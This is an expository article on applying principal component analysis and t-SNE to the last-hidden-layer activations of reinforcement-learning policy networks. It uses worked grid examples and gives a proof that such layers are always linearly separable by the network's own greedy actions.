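# Principal component analysis of a policy network's hidden activations: what it shows about what a reinforcement-learning agent has learned

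## Policy networks, hidden layers and principal components

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment that returns rewards. Many agents run on a neural network, and reading a large network's weights reveals little about what it does. A common way to study such a network is to record the numbers its last hidden layer produces on many inputs, reduce them to two or three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), and plot each input as a point coloured by the action the agent chose. The points often fall into patches of one colour. Whether these patches are a sign that the network has learned to organise its inputs depends on how the network and PCA work.

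### An agent on a small grid

In this example, an agent moves on a board with three columns and three rows. It starts at the bottom left, and the goal is at the top right. At each step the agent receives an observation, which here is the column and row of its square, counted from the bottom left. It then takes one of two actions, up or right. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0. A move off the board ends the game.

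A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, from stochastic policies, which assign a probability to every action in each state. The state is the full situation, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. On this board they are the same. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, the centre square has a return of 0.9 under good play, because the reward of 1 arrives on the second move and is discounted once.

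### From observation to action

A lookup table would work for nine squares but not for video-game screens or camera images, so a neural network replaces it. A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation and returns a score or probability for each available action. Its hidden layers are between the input and the output. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, h.

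A network for the board can be tiny. Let it have one hidden layer of two units, with weights picked by hand to keep the arithmetic easy:

h₁ = 2 × column + row − 3

h₂ = column + 2 × row − 3

Now put the agent on the top-middle square, column 2 and row 3. The activation vector is h = (4, 5).

The last step is the readout, the final linear layer, which computes one score per action. The score is called a logit, and for action k it is

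z_k = w_k·h + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights, one for each hidden unit, b_k is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Let "right" have weights (0, 1) and constant 0.5, and let "up" have weights (1, 0) and constant 0. On the top-middle square the logits are then 5.5 for right and 4 for up. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

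p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

which gives about 0.82 for right and 0.18 for up.

The agent can choose a move from these probabilities in two ways. It can take the greedy action, which is always the one with the highest score, in this case right. Or it can sample an action at random according to the probabilities. More likely actions are drawn more often, but "no single outcome is guaranteed" (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). An agent that samples would move up, off the board, on roughly one in five visits to this square. The network and the activation vector are the same in both cases, and only the recorded action can differ.

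Real policy networks are much bigger but mostly end in the same way. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) write every policy in their experiments as an encoder followed by one linear layer, W·f(s) + b, where f(s) is the encoder's output for the state s. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) used the standard network for Atari video games for all the agents they trained. Its input is the four latest frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers (which scan an image with small filters) and one fully connected layer process the frames. For most of the algorithms they compared, the fully connected layer feeds an output with one unit per valid action. The coloured plots show the activations of this fully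 connected layer, which is the last hidden layer.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2013, has the same structure, and it counts as a policy network because it returns one score per action. Unlike logits, these scores are estimates of return, in units of reward. Adding 100 to both logits above would not change the probabilities, because only the difference between them matters. Training moves the DQN's estimate for an action towards r + γ·max Q, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. On the centre square, moving right earns no immediate reward and leads to a square whose best action is worth 1, so the target is 0.9. The target for moving up is also 0.9. On the top-middle square, the targets are 1 for right and 0 for up. A DQN usually takes the action with the largest estimate, but sometimes moves at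 random to explore.

This difference affects what the last hidden layer has to represent. In a well-trained DQN, that layer must carry information about how good the situation is, because the readout has to compute returns from it. A network trained only to produce action probabilities could in principle do without that information. But some designs, including two of those that Such and colleagues trained, also output an estimate of the state's value, so their last hidden layer must carry it too.

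### What PCA computes

PCA aims to replace many variables with a few new ones that keep as much of the variance as possible. It is much older than policy networks. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to the statisticians Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling, and note that it became practical for all but very small datasets only once computers were widely available.

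Suppose a researcher has recorded n activation vectors of p numbers each. The first step is to centre them: subtract from each unit's activations that unit's mean over the whole recording. The second is to form the covariance matrix S, a p-by-p table with the variance of each unit on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. The third is to find the eigenvectors of S, the directions a of length 1 for which

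S a = λ a

The eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the points along a. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, the direction along which the points spread most. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Projecting a centred activation vector onto a component gives the vector's score, which is its coordinate in the plot. Some authors use "principal component" for the variable formed by these scores instead of the direction.

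The explained variance of a component is its share of the total variance, which is its eigenvalue λ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The shares of several components can be added together. Jolliffe and Cadima call this percentage a fundamental tool for judging a two- or three-dimensional plot. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 70% of the variance, a cut-off they describe as subjective. For a plot, people often keep two or three components regardless of the percentage.

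The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the same data may come out mirrored in different software. Some analysts also standardise the variables, dividing each by its standard deviation before the analysis, which changes the components and the percentages of variance they explain. This is usually done when variables have different units of measurement, such as centimetres and kilograms. Hidden activations have no units of measurement, so analysts can choose whether to standardise them. The analysis in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which compares the activity of an artificial agent with that of a fruit fly, centres the activations but does not standardise them.

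### A worked example

The grid network has two hidden units, so the calculation can be done by hand. The activation vectors for the centre square and its four neighbours are (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4), with mean (3, 3). Subtracting the mean gives (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

For each unit the squares of the centred values add up to 10, and the products of the two units' values add up to 8. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 2.5 for each unit and a covariance of 2, so

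S = [2.5, 2; 2, 2.5]

The eigenvalues solve (2.5 − λ)² − 2² = 0, which gives λ = 4.5 and λ = 0.5. The first component points along (1, 1), where both units rise together, and the second along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. Dividing each vector by √2 gives it length 1. The total variance is 5, so the first component explains 4.5/5 = 90% of it and the second 10%.

| Square (column, row) | h | Moves to goal | Greedy action | Score on first component | Score on second component |
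|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-middle (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 3 | right | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| Bottom-middle (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | up | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| Centre (2, 2) | (3, 3) | 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| Top-middle (2, 3) | (4, 5) | 1 | right | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| Right-middle (3, 2) | (5, 4) | 1 | up | 2.12 | 0.71 |

The first component tracks how close the agent is to the goal. The second component reflects the action. Both "up" squares score 0.71 on it, and the "right" squares score zero or less.

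The calculation did not use the action labels in the fourth column of the table, which serve only to colour the points afterwards. PCA is an unsupervised method, and the Stanford lecture slides *Unsupervised Learning* explain that such methods use only the measured features, with no outcome to predict. We can check this by keeping the five activation vectors and changing only the readout, so that "right" scores h₁ + h₂ and "up" always scores 5. The greedy action is then up on the two squares furthest from the goal and right on the other three, so the colours divide along the first component instead of the second. The components, the squares' scores on them and the 90% do not change.

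An example with real data also shows that PCA does not use labels. Jolliffe and Cadima apply it to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, which palaeontologists suspected came from more than one species. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and measures overall size. The second explains 16.7% and reflects shape, and it separates a compact cluster, probably a single species, from a looser group. Because the two components together explain more than 95% of the variance, Jolliffe and Cadima could reasonably treat a plot of them as a good approximation of the full data.

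Plots of neural network activations can be much less accurate. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies PCA to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, using vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers taken from just before the part of the network that produces the action. The first two components explain about 50% of the variance, which is a large share for two directions out of thousands, but a two-dimensional plot still leaves out the other half. The components most closely related to behaviour also aren't necessarily the first ones. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, the second and eighth components were the pair, out of the ten searched, that best matched the trained agent's turning and forward speed.

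### How the plots became customary

The fashion for such plots in reinforcement learning dates from 2015, when DeepMind published a fuller account of the DQN. The team took the activations of the network's last hidden layer on frames from the game Space Invaders and mapped them to two dimensions, using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) rather than PCA. For one map, they combined two hours of the agent's play with 30 minutes of a human's and coloured the points by player rather than by action. The human's points and the agent's showed similar structure, and the team concluded that the network's representations generalised to situations that its own policy had not produced.

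t-SNE is a nonlinear method. It arranges points on the page so that near neighbours in the original space stay near each other, and Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, who followed up the 2015 map with a detailed study of DQNs on three Atari games, value it for showing structure at many scales in one picture. The price is that the axes mean nothing in particular. Vamshi and Yang object that methods of this family often distort local relations or fail to give a consistent global structure. A principal component, by contrast, is a fixed weighted sum of hidden units. Anyone can write it down, apply it to a new input, or compare its direction with the readout's weights, and that last comparison is out of reach with a t-SNE map.

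In 2018, Such and colleagues listed t-SNE maps among the field's "standard analysis pipelines" and noted that many papers included one. PCA came into use alongside t-SNE. For instance, *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) used it to compare trained networks with untrained ones. Far fewer papers focus on these maps. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, selected up to 2024, and finds three that centre on visualising a network's internal representation, all of them about DQNs playing Atari games. Most published maps seem to be one figure among several in a paper about something else, where they get little scrutiny.

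In a plot coloured by greedy action, the readout computes each point's colour from the same activation vector that fixes its position. The colour is therefore not an independent fact about the input, as species would be in a plot of tooth measurements. The grid network's five squares group neatly by colour even though the network is untrained, so such grouping does not by itself show that an agent has learned anything.

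## From recorded activations to a plot coloured by action

Making the plot requires choosing which states to record, which layer to read, whether to rescale its units, how many components to keep, and which label sets the colours. Zahavy and colleagues trained a DQN, let it play, and saved the screen image and the activations of the last hidden layer for each state it visited. The activations formed a table with 120,000 rows, one per game state, and 512 columns, one per hidden unit. To make the table faster to process, they used PCA to reduce the 512 columns to 50, then used t-SNE to arrange the states on a map. They coloured the map by one feature after another, clicked on points to see the matching game images, and sorted the points into clusters by hand. They concluded that the DQN groups game states in a hierarchy, although nobody had trained it to do so.

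Different choices at any of these steps would have given a different picture.

### The recorded states

PCA gives every recorded point the same weight, so a state that the agent visits a hundred times counts a hundred times. If the grid agent always takes its greedy action, it goes right, up, right, up and reaches the goal. Every episode then contains the same four squares before the goal, with activation vectors (0, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 4). PCA on these four points gives a first component with 98% of the variance, compared with 90% for PCA on all nine squares of the board. The second component, which reflects the action, has less than 2% of the variance instead of 10%, even though the network is the same.

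States usually come from the agent's own episodes. Vamshi and Yang run a trained agent for a set number of steps and save each encoded state with the policy's output. Because a skilled agent seldom gets into trouble, such a recording may include few bad situations. To address this, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, made the agent act at random one time in five. They ran 64 copies of a game for 500 steps each and kept nearly 25,000 states. Purely random play would add more variety, but a random player often fails early, so the plot would cover little beyond the opening of the game.

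Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, controlled the starting points instead. Their agent drives a car out of a valley in the standard task Mountain Car, where the state is just a position and a velocity. They started the car from 100 combinations of the two, spaced evenly over the whole range, and let the policy run from each one to the goal. Activations can also be recorded without running episodes. *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021) used 500 random inputs, each combining one of 2,500 locations in an arena with one of 18 sensory cues. Unlike episodes, which cover only the situations the agent reaches, such inputs also show how the network responds to situations the agent may never meet.

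Comparing two agents is harder because each training run produces its own hidden units, so their activations have no axes in common. To get around this, Such and colleagues mapped the 1,024 bits of the game console's memory, which mean the same thing whichever agent is playing. The resulting map compares the situations the agents reach but shows nothing about their hidden layers.

### Layer, scaling and number of components

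The last hidden layer is the natural choice for a plot about actions because it is the readout's only input, but some researchers use more than one layer. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat a fixed "victim" in simulated robot games such as a penalty shootout. To see how these opponents affected the victim's network, the researchers joined the activations of two 64-unit layers into one vector of 128 numbers. When one layer feeds the other, a pattern in the joint plot can come from information that the later layer has discarded.

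The researcher next decides whether to standardise the units. On the grid network this would change nothing, since both units have a variance of 2.5 on the five squares. In a layer of 512 units the variances can differ widely, and without standardising, a few units with high variance may determine the first components. Standardising makes a unit that barely varies count as much as one that varies a lot. The researcher has to drop any constant unit first, because its standard deviation is zero. Remman and Lekkas report that several of their policy's 64 units were either constant or closely correlated with others. Neither version of the plot is the true one, because the readout's weights can compensate for the scale of any unit.

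Analyses that use PCA as an intermediate step often keep more components than a plot can show. *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* keeps enough to explain 95% of the variance. Remman and Lekkas arrived at 99.9% by trial and error, which took 13 components. They used PCA only to get this number and did the reduction itself with PaCMAP, a nonlinear method that aims to preserve both local and global structure. They chose PaCMAP's most influential setting by drawing maps at many values and looking for the clearest separation.

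These steps affected what Remman and Lekkas found when they grouped stretches of the car's trajectories with a clustering algorithm and interpreted the clusters as types of behaviour. The algorithm found 17 clusters in the original 64 dimensions and 42 in the reduced space. They prefer the finer grouping because the 17 clusters mixed different behaviours, such as accelerating left and accelerating right. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowing the task well and would be hard to make for a network whose states nobody can draw.

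### The label behind the colour

The activation vector determines the greedy action, so colouring points by sampled action instead adds noise to the plot. In a recording of sampled play on the grid, points of both colours would lie exactly on top of each other for the top-middle square. If a policy gives two actions nearly equal probability, the sampled colours will look thoroughly mixed even where the greedy colours have a clean border. Remman and Lekkas avoided this problem by using the policy's mean action at each step.

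An expert's action is the move a strong player or an exact solver would make, so it does not depend on the network. If points group by the expert's action, the activations carry information about the right move, including in states where the agent chooses the wrong one. That information may already be present in the observation, which is why researchers also plot untrained networks.

Reward is a poor label where rewards are rare. On the board only the last move is rewarded, so nearly every point would have the same colour. Value is more useful, but a DQN's estimated value for a state is its highest action score, and the readout computes those scores from h. The readout therefore partly accounts for a smooth gradient of estimated value across the plot, as it does for the pattern of action colours. The return the agent later collects is an independent label.

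Zahavy and colleagues tried most of these labels on their maps, along with when each state occurred and features they extracted from the screen for each game, such as the player's position or the number of lives left. They found the game-specific features very powerful, but these took a lot of manual work. Trying so many labels is risky because, with enough of them, some will match the layout by chance.

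### PCA compared with t-SNE

t-SNE starts from neighbourhoods. For each point i it turns the distances d to all other points into probabilities,

p(j | i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

so that near points get high values and far points get values close to zero. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The algorithm then places the points on the page, computes similar probabilities from their positions there, and moves the points step by step to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together. The starting positions are usually random, and the process can settle into different final layouts.

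t-SNE is good at showing many groups at once. If activations form ten tight, equally large groups, each at the same distance from all the others, the variance between groups is spread equally over nine dimensions. The first two principal components capture only two ninths of it, so some groups will probably overlap in the plot. t-SNE can separate all ten in a two-dimensional plot, and there are proofs that it will if the groups are compact and far enough apart.

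Groups that look well separated on a t-SNE map may be barely separated in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to all squared distances leaves the t-SNE result unchanged. In the formula above, the constant contributes the same factor to the top and bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. Suppose points in the same group are at distance 1 and points in different groups are at distance 3, giving squared distances of 1 and 9. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.44. The groups are now almost indistinguishable by distance, but the map is identical. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a real set of 2,638 cells, and its map was essentially indistinguishable from the original. They also found that adding a single point at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters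 could destroy the visible grouping.

In the extreme case, where all points are equally far from each other, the best possible map by t-SNE's own criterion puts every point in the same place, according to *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026). *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) repeats a warning from bioinformatics that the relative positions and sizes of t-SNE clusters may not match those in the original space.

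Perplexity is another setting the analyst can choose. Gleave and colleagues tried eight values between 5 and 1,000 and kept 250 because it gave the clearest picture with a moderate number of clusters. Their published map shows the victim's activations in separate regions depending on its opponent, but choosing the perplexity for clarity would tend to favour such a result. They also fitted a probability model to the victim's activations against a normal opponent and found that the activations against the adversarial opponent were the least likely under it. This is stronger evidence than the map because it does not depend on the choice of perplexity.

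Unlike t-SNE, PCA has no perplexity setting or random start, so the same data give the same components, apart from their sign. Projection onto components can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so groups that are far apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the full layer. A gap in a PCA plot is therefore good evidence that the layer separates the groups, whereas a gap in a t-SNE plot is doubtful evidence. An overlap in a PCA plot is only weak evidence that the groups are close in the layer, because they may still be far apart along a component that the plot leaves out.

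PCA can be unstable when two components have nearly equal variance, because a slightly different recording may swap them or rotate them into each other. PCA can also miss structure. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show three datasets with the same principal components: a single cloud of points, a mixture of clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

Zhang and colleagues object to t-SNE especially because it is unstable. When they removed half the states or changed the random seed, the map of the same agent changed drastically. They also object that the earlier Atari studies needed manual sorting, and that Atari scenes are so uniform that clusters might reflect similar pixels. Their experiments use Procgen, a set of games in which a program generates new levels.

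Their replacement has two parts, both trained along with the agent. The first is a small network that maps each activation vector to a point in the plane. Its training objective keeps the similarities between pairs of points close to those in the full layer. The second is a list of reference points in the plane. Each state is assigned to the nearest one, which gives it a cluster number without manual sorting. The policy receives this number as an additional input. In the game Ninja, the clusters correspond to stretches of play such as small jumps or touching the mushroom at the end of the level. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and rated their agreement with statements about how interpretable the clusters were. The average rating was above 4 out of 5 in most cases. The version they presented at NeurIPS in 2025, *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through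 Semantic Clustering*, also reports that game scores stayed comparable.

The new map did not change when Zhang and colleagues halved the number of states or altered the seed, because the trained mapping network is a fixed function that always sends a given state to the same point. Fixed principal components also have this property. A more serious problem is that the method changes the agent it describes. Zhang and colleagues say that their extra training objectives make clusters denser, including in the full layer. When they ran t-SNE on an ordinary agent without the added module, the points spread out and formed no clear clusters. Their clusters are therefore good evidence about agents trained this way, but little evidence that a standard policy network organises its inputs by meaning.

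### Curves and clumps from time alone

Successive states in an episode resemble each other. In the usual Atari set-up, each input contains four frames, and the next input repeats three of them. Activations therefore tend to change gradually, and this gradual change alone is enough to produce striking shapes in a PCA plot.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens with a random walk, where each point is the previous point plus independent noise. They were interested in how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics holds for any sequence of vectors. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the explained variance of component k is

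6 / (π²k²)

which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A walk with no preferred direction thus passes the common 70% rule with two components.

The shape of the plot is fixed too. At step t of a walk with n steps, the score on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first score moves steadily from one end of its range to the other, while the second crosses its range and returns, so plotting one against the other traces a smooth U. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formula very closely.

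Colouring the points by action can suggest a relationship that doesn't exist. If an agent moves right for the first half of an episode and up for the second half, and its activations are just a random walk, the first principal component score is positive until the midpoint and negative afterwards, or the reverse. The plot then shows two clean groups of colour, one on each side of zero, although the activations contain no information about actions.

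The derivation has more dimensions than steps, but the effect also occurs in the opposite case, where a hidden layer has a few hundred units and a recording may have thousands of steps. A reader of the blog post *the purposeful drunkard* points out in a comment that the first component's share of the variance tends to be at least 61% whatever the numbers of steps and dimensions. The reader adds that several independent walks are needed for PCA to behave as people expect, which in practice means recording many separate episodes.

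Real activations also do not wander off for ever. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein treat a walk with a pull towards the centre, where each step removes a fraction α of the current distance. The variance of component k is then roughly proportional to

1 / (4π²k²(1 − α)/n² + α²)

With α = 0.01, the influence of the walk's past position decays over about 100 steps. In an episode of 100 steps, the first term dominates and the components' variances fall off as in a free random walk. In an episode of 10,000 steps, the second term dominates for the early components, and the first five have nearly equal variances. Short episodes with slowly changing scenes are therefore the most likely to produce false structure.

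Neuroscientists have found the same problem in brain recordings. Dyer and Kording's article is a commentary on Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which showed that PCA on smooth signals, or on time-shifted copies of one signal, yields wave-like components even if nothing in the data oscillates. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains why this happens with shifted copies. If every neuron follows the same signal z(t), one component describes them all. If each neuron i runs ahead by its own small time τᵢ, its activity is approximately z(t) + τᵢz′(t), up to a constant factor, and the rate of change z′ appears as a second component. In simulations for *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, random delays of this kind were enough to produce a horseshoe in the plane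 of the first two components. Hidden units that rely on older frames in a stack of four could cause similar delays in a policy network.

Most clustering algorithms also have trouble here, because they assume independent samples. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, used an algorithm that takes time into account by assigning a state to a cluster only if the states just before and after it are also close to that cluster. On the game Breakout, one of the 20 clusters matched the skill of carving a tunnel through the left side of the wall. This is a sensible way to find phases of play, but an algorithm that favours continuity in time will find phases in any slowly changing sequence, so the clusters alone are not evidence that the network has learned to separate them.

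The same caution applies to *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where clusters in the memory layer of a navigation agent matched segments of its route, since points on the same segment are close in time and come from similar views. However, the pattern appeared frequently in well-trained agents, and clusters often separated a long path from a shortcut, which is some evidence that the clusters reflect what the agent learned.

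A simple check is to shift the action labels by a random number of steps within each episode, wrapping the end round to the beginning and leaving the activations unchanged. The shifted labels change as slowly as the real ones but no longer match the states. If the colours still separate about as well as before, continuity in time explains the groups.

### Scores in place of judgement by eye

That comparison needs a number for how well the colours separate. One candidate is the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points of the same colour, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other colour. The score is

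s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, and high values mean compact groups with wide gaps. A full calculation needs the distance between every pair of points, about 7 billion pairs for 120,000 states, so researchers often take a random sample. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026), a study of Atari players, reports silhouettes from such samples alongside its t-SNE maps.

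A silhouette score should come from the activations themselves or from the principal components in the plot, not from the coordinates of a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map can have a perfect score of 1 even when the score of the original data is arbitrarily close to zero.

A single threshold on the second component separates the five grid squares by greedy action without error, even though their silhouette score is −0.18, which would normally indicate overlapping groups. The score is low because the squares for each action are spread out along the first component, so the two "up" squares are further from each other than from most of the "right" squares. The silhouette measures whether the squares for each action form compact clusters, which a policy network does not need to choose actions.

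To test whether a boundary separates the colours, the researcher fits a linear classifier to the plotted components and counts how often it predicts the correct colour. In the grid example, the best cut on the first component alone classifies three of the five squares correctly, which is no better than always guessing "right", while the best cut on the second component classifies all five correctly.

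The test data must come from whole episodes set aside beforehand. If the researcher instead splits individual states at random between the training and test sets, nearly every test state has a close neighbour in time in the training set, and a flexible classifier can score well by matching neighbours. The researcher should also fit the PCA only on the training episodes.

Accuracy also needs a baseline, because a classifier that always predicts "right" scores 90% on an agent that moves right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy for each action, so always guessing the same one of two actions scores 50%. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* uses it for a linear classifier that predicts whether an artificial fly will next turn left or right from activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. The researchers also made the prediction from the fly's movements alone,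 to see how well behaviour predicts the turn without the activity. The equivalent for an action plot would be to predict the action from the time elapsed in the episode or from the raw observation.

Finally, a linear classifier can be trained to predict the action from the two plotted components, then from the full layer. If its accuracy is 70% on the two components and 99% on all 512 units, the layer contains a boundary between the actions that is mostly not visible in the plot.

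## Why the last hidden layer is always separable by the network's own choice

If the activations of the last hidden layer are labeled with the network's own greedy actions, some linear classifier can sort them without error. This is true of every policy network with a linear readout, trained or untrained, so a researcher can know the best possible result on the full layer before fitting anything.

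The usual reading of a coloured plot overlooks this. Written out, the reading has four steps:

1. In the plot, the points group by the action the agent chose.
2. So the last hidden layer is linearly separable by action.
3. A layer becomes separable by action only through training.
4. So the network has learned to organise its inputs by what to do.

A layer can be separable without training. An early finding in *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018) could be misread as showing otherwise. The researchers froze a trained agent's weights, recorded 50,000 pairs of hidden activations and actions, and reported that the hidden units had fallen into three sets, one each for staying still, moving up and moving down.

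The idea comes from work on classification, where it is correct. Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, write that a classifying network has to make the data classes linearly separable in its final hidden layer, and the blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* describes hidden layers similarly. But in classification the labels come with the data. Someone has already decided which photographs show cats, and a network with random weights will usually mislabel many of them.

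*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) gives the example of a network that has to tell which of two interlocked rings a point is on. No flat surface can separate the rings while they are linked, so a network with a linear final layer must unlink them first. If it fails, its last hidden layer is not separable by ring, but it is still separable by the network's own answers, because the network gives the wrong answer for part of a ring.

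### The proof

Action k is greedy at the activation vector h when its logit is higher than every other logit. Subtracting the two logits gives the condition

(w_k − w_j)·h + b_k − b_j > 0 for every other action j

For a single j, the points that meet this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line if the layer has two units, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in general. The region of action k is the overlap of all these half-spaces.

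Such a region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, give a short proof, which they take from a standard textbook. Suppose action k is greedy at two points, h_A and h_B. Any point on the line between them has the form λh_A + (1 − λ)h_B, with λ between 0 and 1. Because the readout is linear, each action's logit at that point is the same mixture of its logits at the two ends:

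z_k = λ z_k(h_A) + (1 − λ) z_k(h_B)

Action k has the highest logit at both ends, so the mixture of its two logits is also the highest. Softmax does not affect this, because it gives the largest logit the largest probability.

The readout is itself the separating classifier, so there is no need to search for one. The proof does not depend on where the weights came from, so it also holds for random weights, and it would hold even if a random-number generator replaced all the hidden layers.

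The guarantee also holds for a policy that ignores its observations. *ReShap* (2026) reports a Ms. Pac-Man agent that chose action 8 at every step of a test recording. Logistic regression needs at least two classes, so the researchers could not fit one to the agent's choices. With only one label, the points are trivially separable, and the plot would show a single colour.

Researchers can use this guarantee to check a recording. Applying the readout's weights to the saved activations should reproduce every greedy action, apart from exact ties. If it doesn't, they have probably saved the wrong layer, or saved the units' values before negative numbers were replaced with zero.

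A newly fitted classifier can still score below 100%, for reasons that have little to do with the network. Many fitting methods penalise large weights, which can leave some points near the borders misclassified. Others fit a separate classifier for each action against all the rest, and this can fail even without a penalty. For example, a network with one hidden unit h might have three actions with logits 0, h − 1 and 2h − 3. The greedy action is 1 when h is below 1, 2 when h is between 1 and 2, and 3 above that. Comparing the three logits classifies every point correctly, but no single threshold on h separates action 2 from the other two.

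### An example with three actions

Suppose the last hidden layer has two rectified linear units (ReLUs) with outputs h₁ and h₂. The readout has weights w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0, 0), and constants b = (0, 0, 1). The logits of the three actions are therefore h₁, h₂ and 1.

With h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis, the region for action 3 is the square in the bottom left corner, where both activations are below 1. Outside the square, the diagonal h₁ = h₂ separates action 1 below it from action 2 above it. All three borders meet at (1, 1).

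The same hidden layer can have a different readout, with arbitrary weights w₁ = (−1, 1), w₂ = (1, −0.5) and w₃ = (0.5, 0.5) and all constants zero. The regions then become three wedges that fan out from the corner (0, 0). Action 2 has the lowest wedge, where h₂ is less than half of h₁. Action 1 has the steepest, where h₂ is more than three times h₁, and action 3 has the wedge between them.

| Activation vector | Logits, first readout | Greedy action | Logits, second readout | Greedy action |
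|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 1 | 1 | −2, 2.5, 2 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 1, 4, 1 | 2 | 3, −1, 2.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5, 0.2, 1 | 3 | −0.3, 0.4, 0.35 | 2 |
| (2, 3) | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1, 0.5, 2.5 | 3 |

The points (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same action under the first readout and different actions under the second. The reverse is true for (3, 1) and (0.5, 0.2). Both sets of labels are linearly separable, although nobody trained either readout.

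No linear readout can assign one action to the points (1, 1) and (3, 3) and another to (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each action's region is convex, so it would have to contain the line segment between its two points. These segments cross at (2, 2), which cannot be in both regions. The absence of this pattern from a recording of greedy actions is therefore not a sign of learning either.

### Where the guarantee does not hold

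The proof holds only if the label identifies the highest of several linear scores, all computed from the recorded activations. Several common set-ups do not meet this condition.

Separability is not guaranteed when the recorded actions were sampled, as with the robot-arm agents in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, or include a DQN's random exploratory moves. With four actions and a random pick one time in ten, about 7.5% of the recorded actions differ from the greedy one, and the activations for those steps can lie anywhere in the layer's activation space. Recomputing the greedy action from the saved activations restores the guarantee.

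Some tasks forbid certain actions in certain states. *ASNets* (2019), which describes policy networks for planning problems, combines the final logits with a list of ones and zeros that marks which actions apply in the current state. Under the first readout above, the point (3, 2) has logits 3, 2 and 1, so action 1 is greedy. In a state where action 1 does not apply, the agent takes action 2. Two states with identical activations can therefore have different labels, and no classifier can separate them using the activations alone. The guarantee still holds among states with the same permitted actions.

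In other networks, the recorded layer is followed by more nonlinear layers. For example, the standard classifier built on the language model RoBERTa has an extra dense layer between the model's last hidden states and the final linear layer. Tětková and colleagues replaced these two layers with a single linear layer. Without that change, the proof would not apply to the model's last hidden states, because they come one layer too early.

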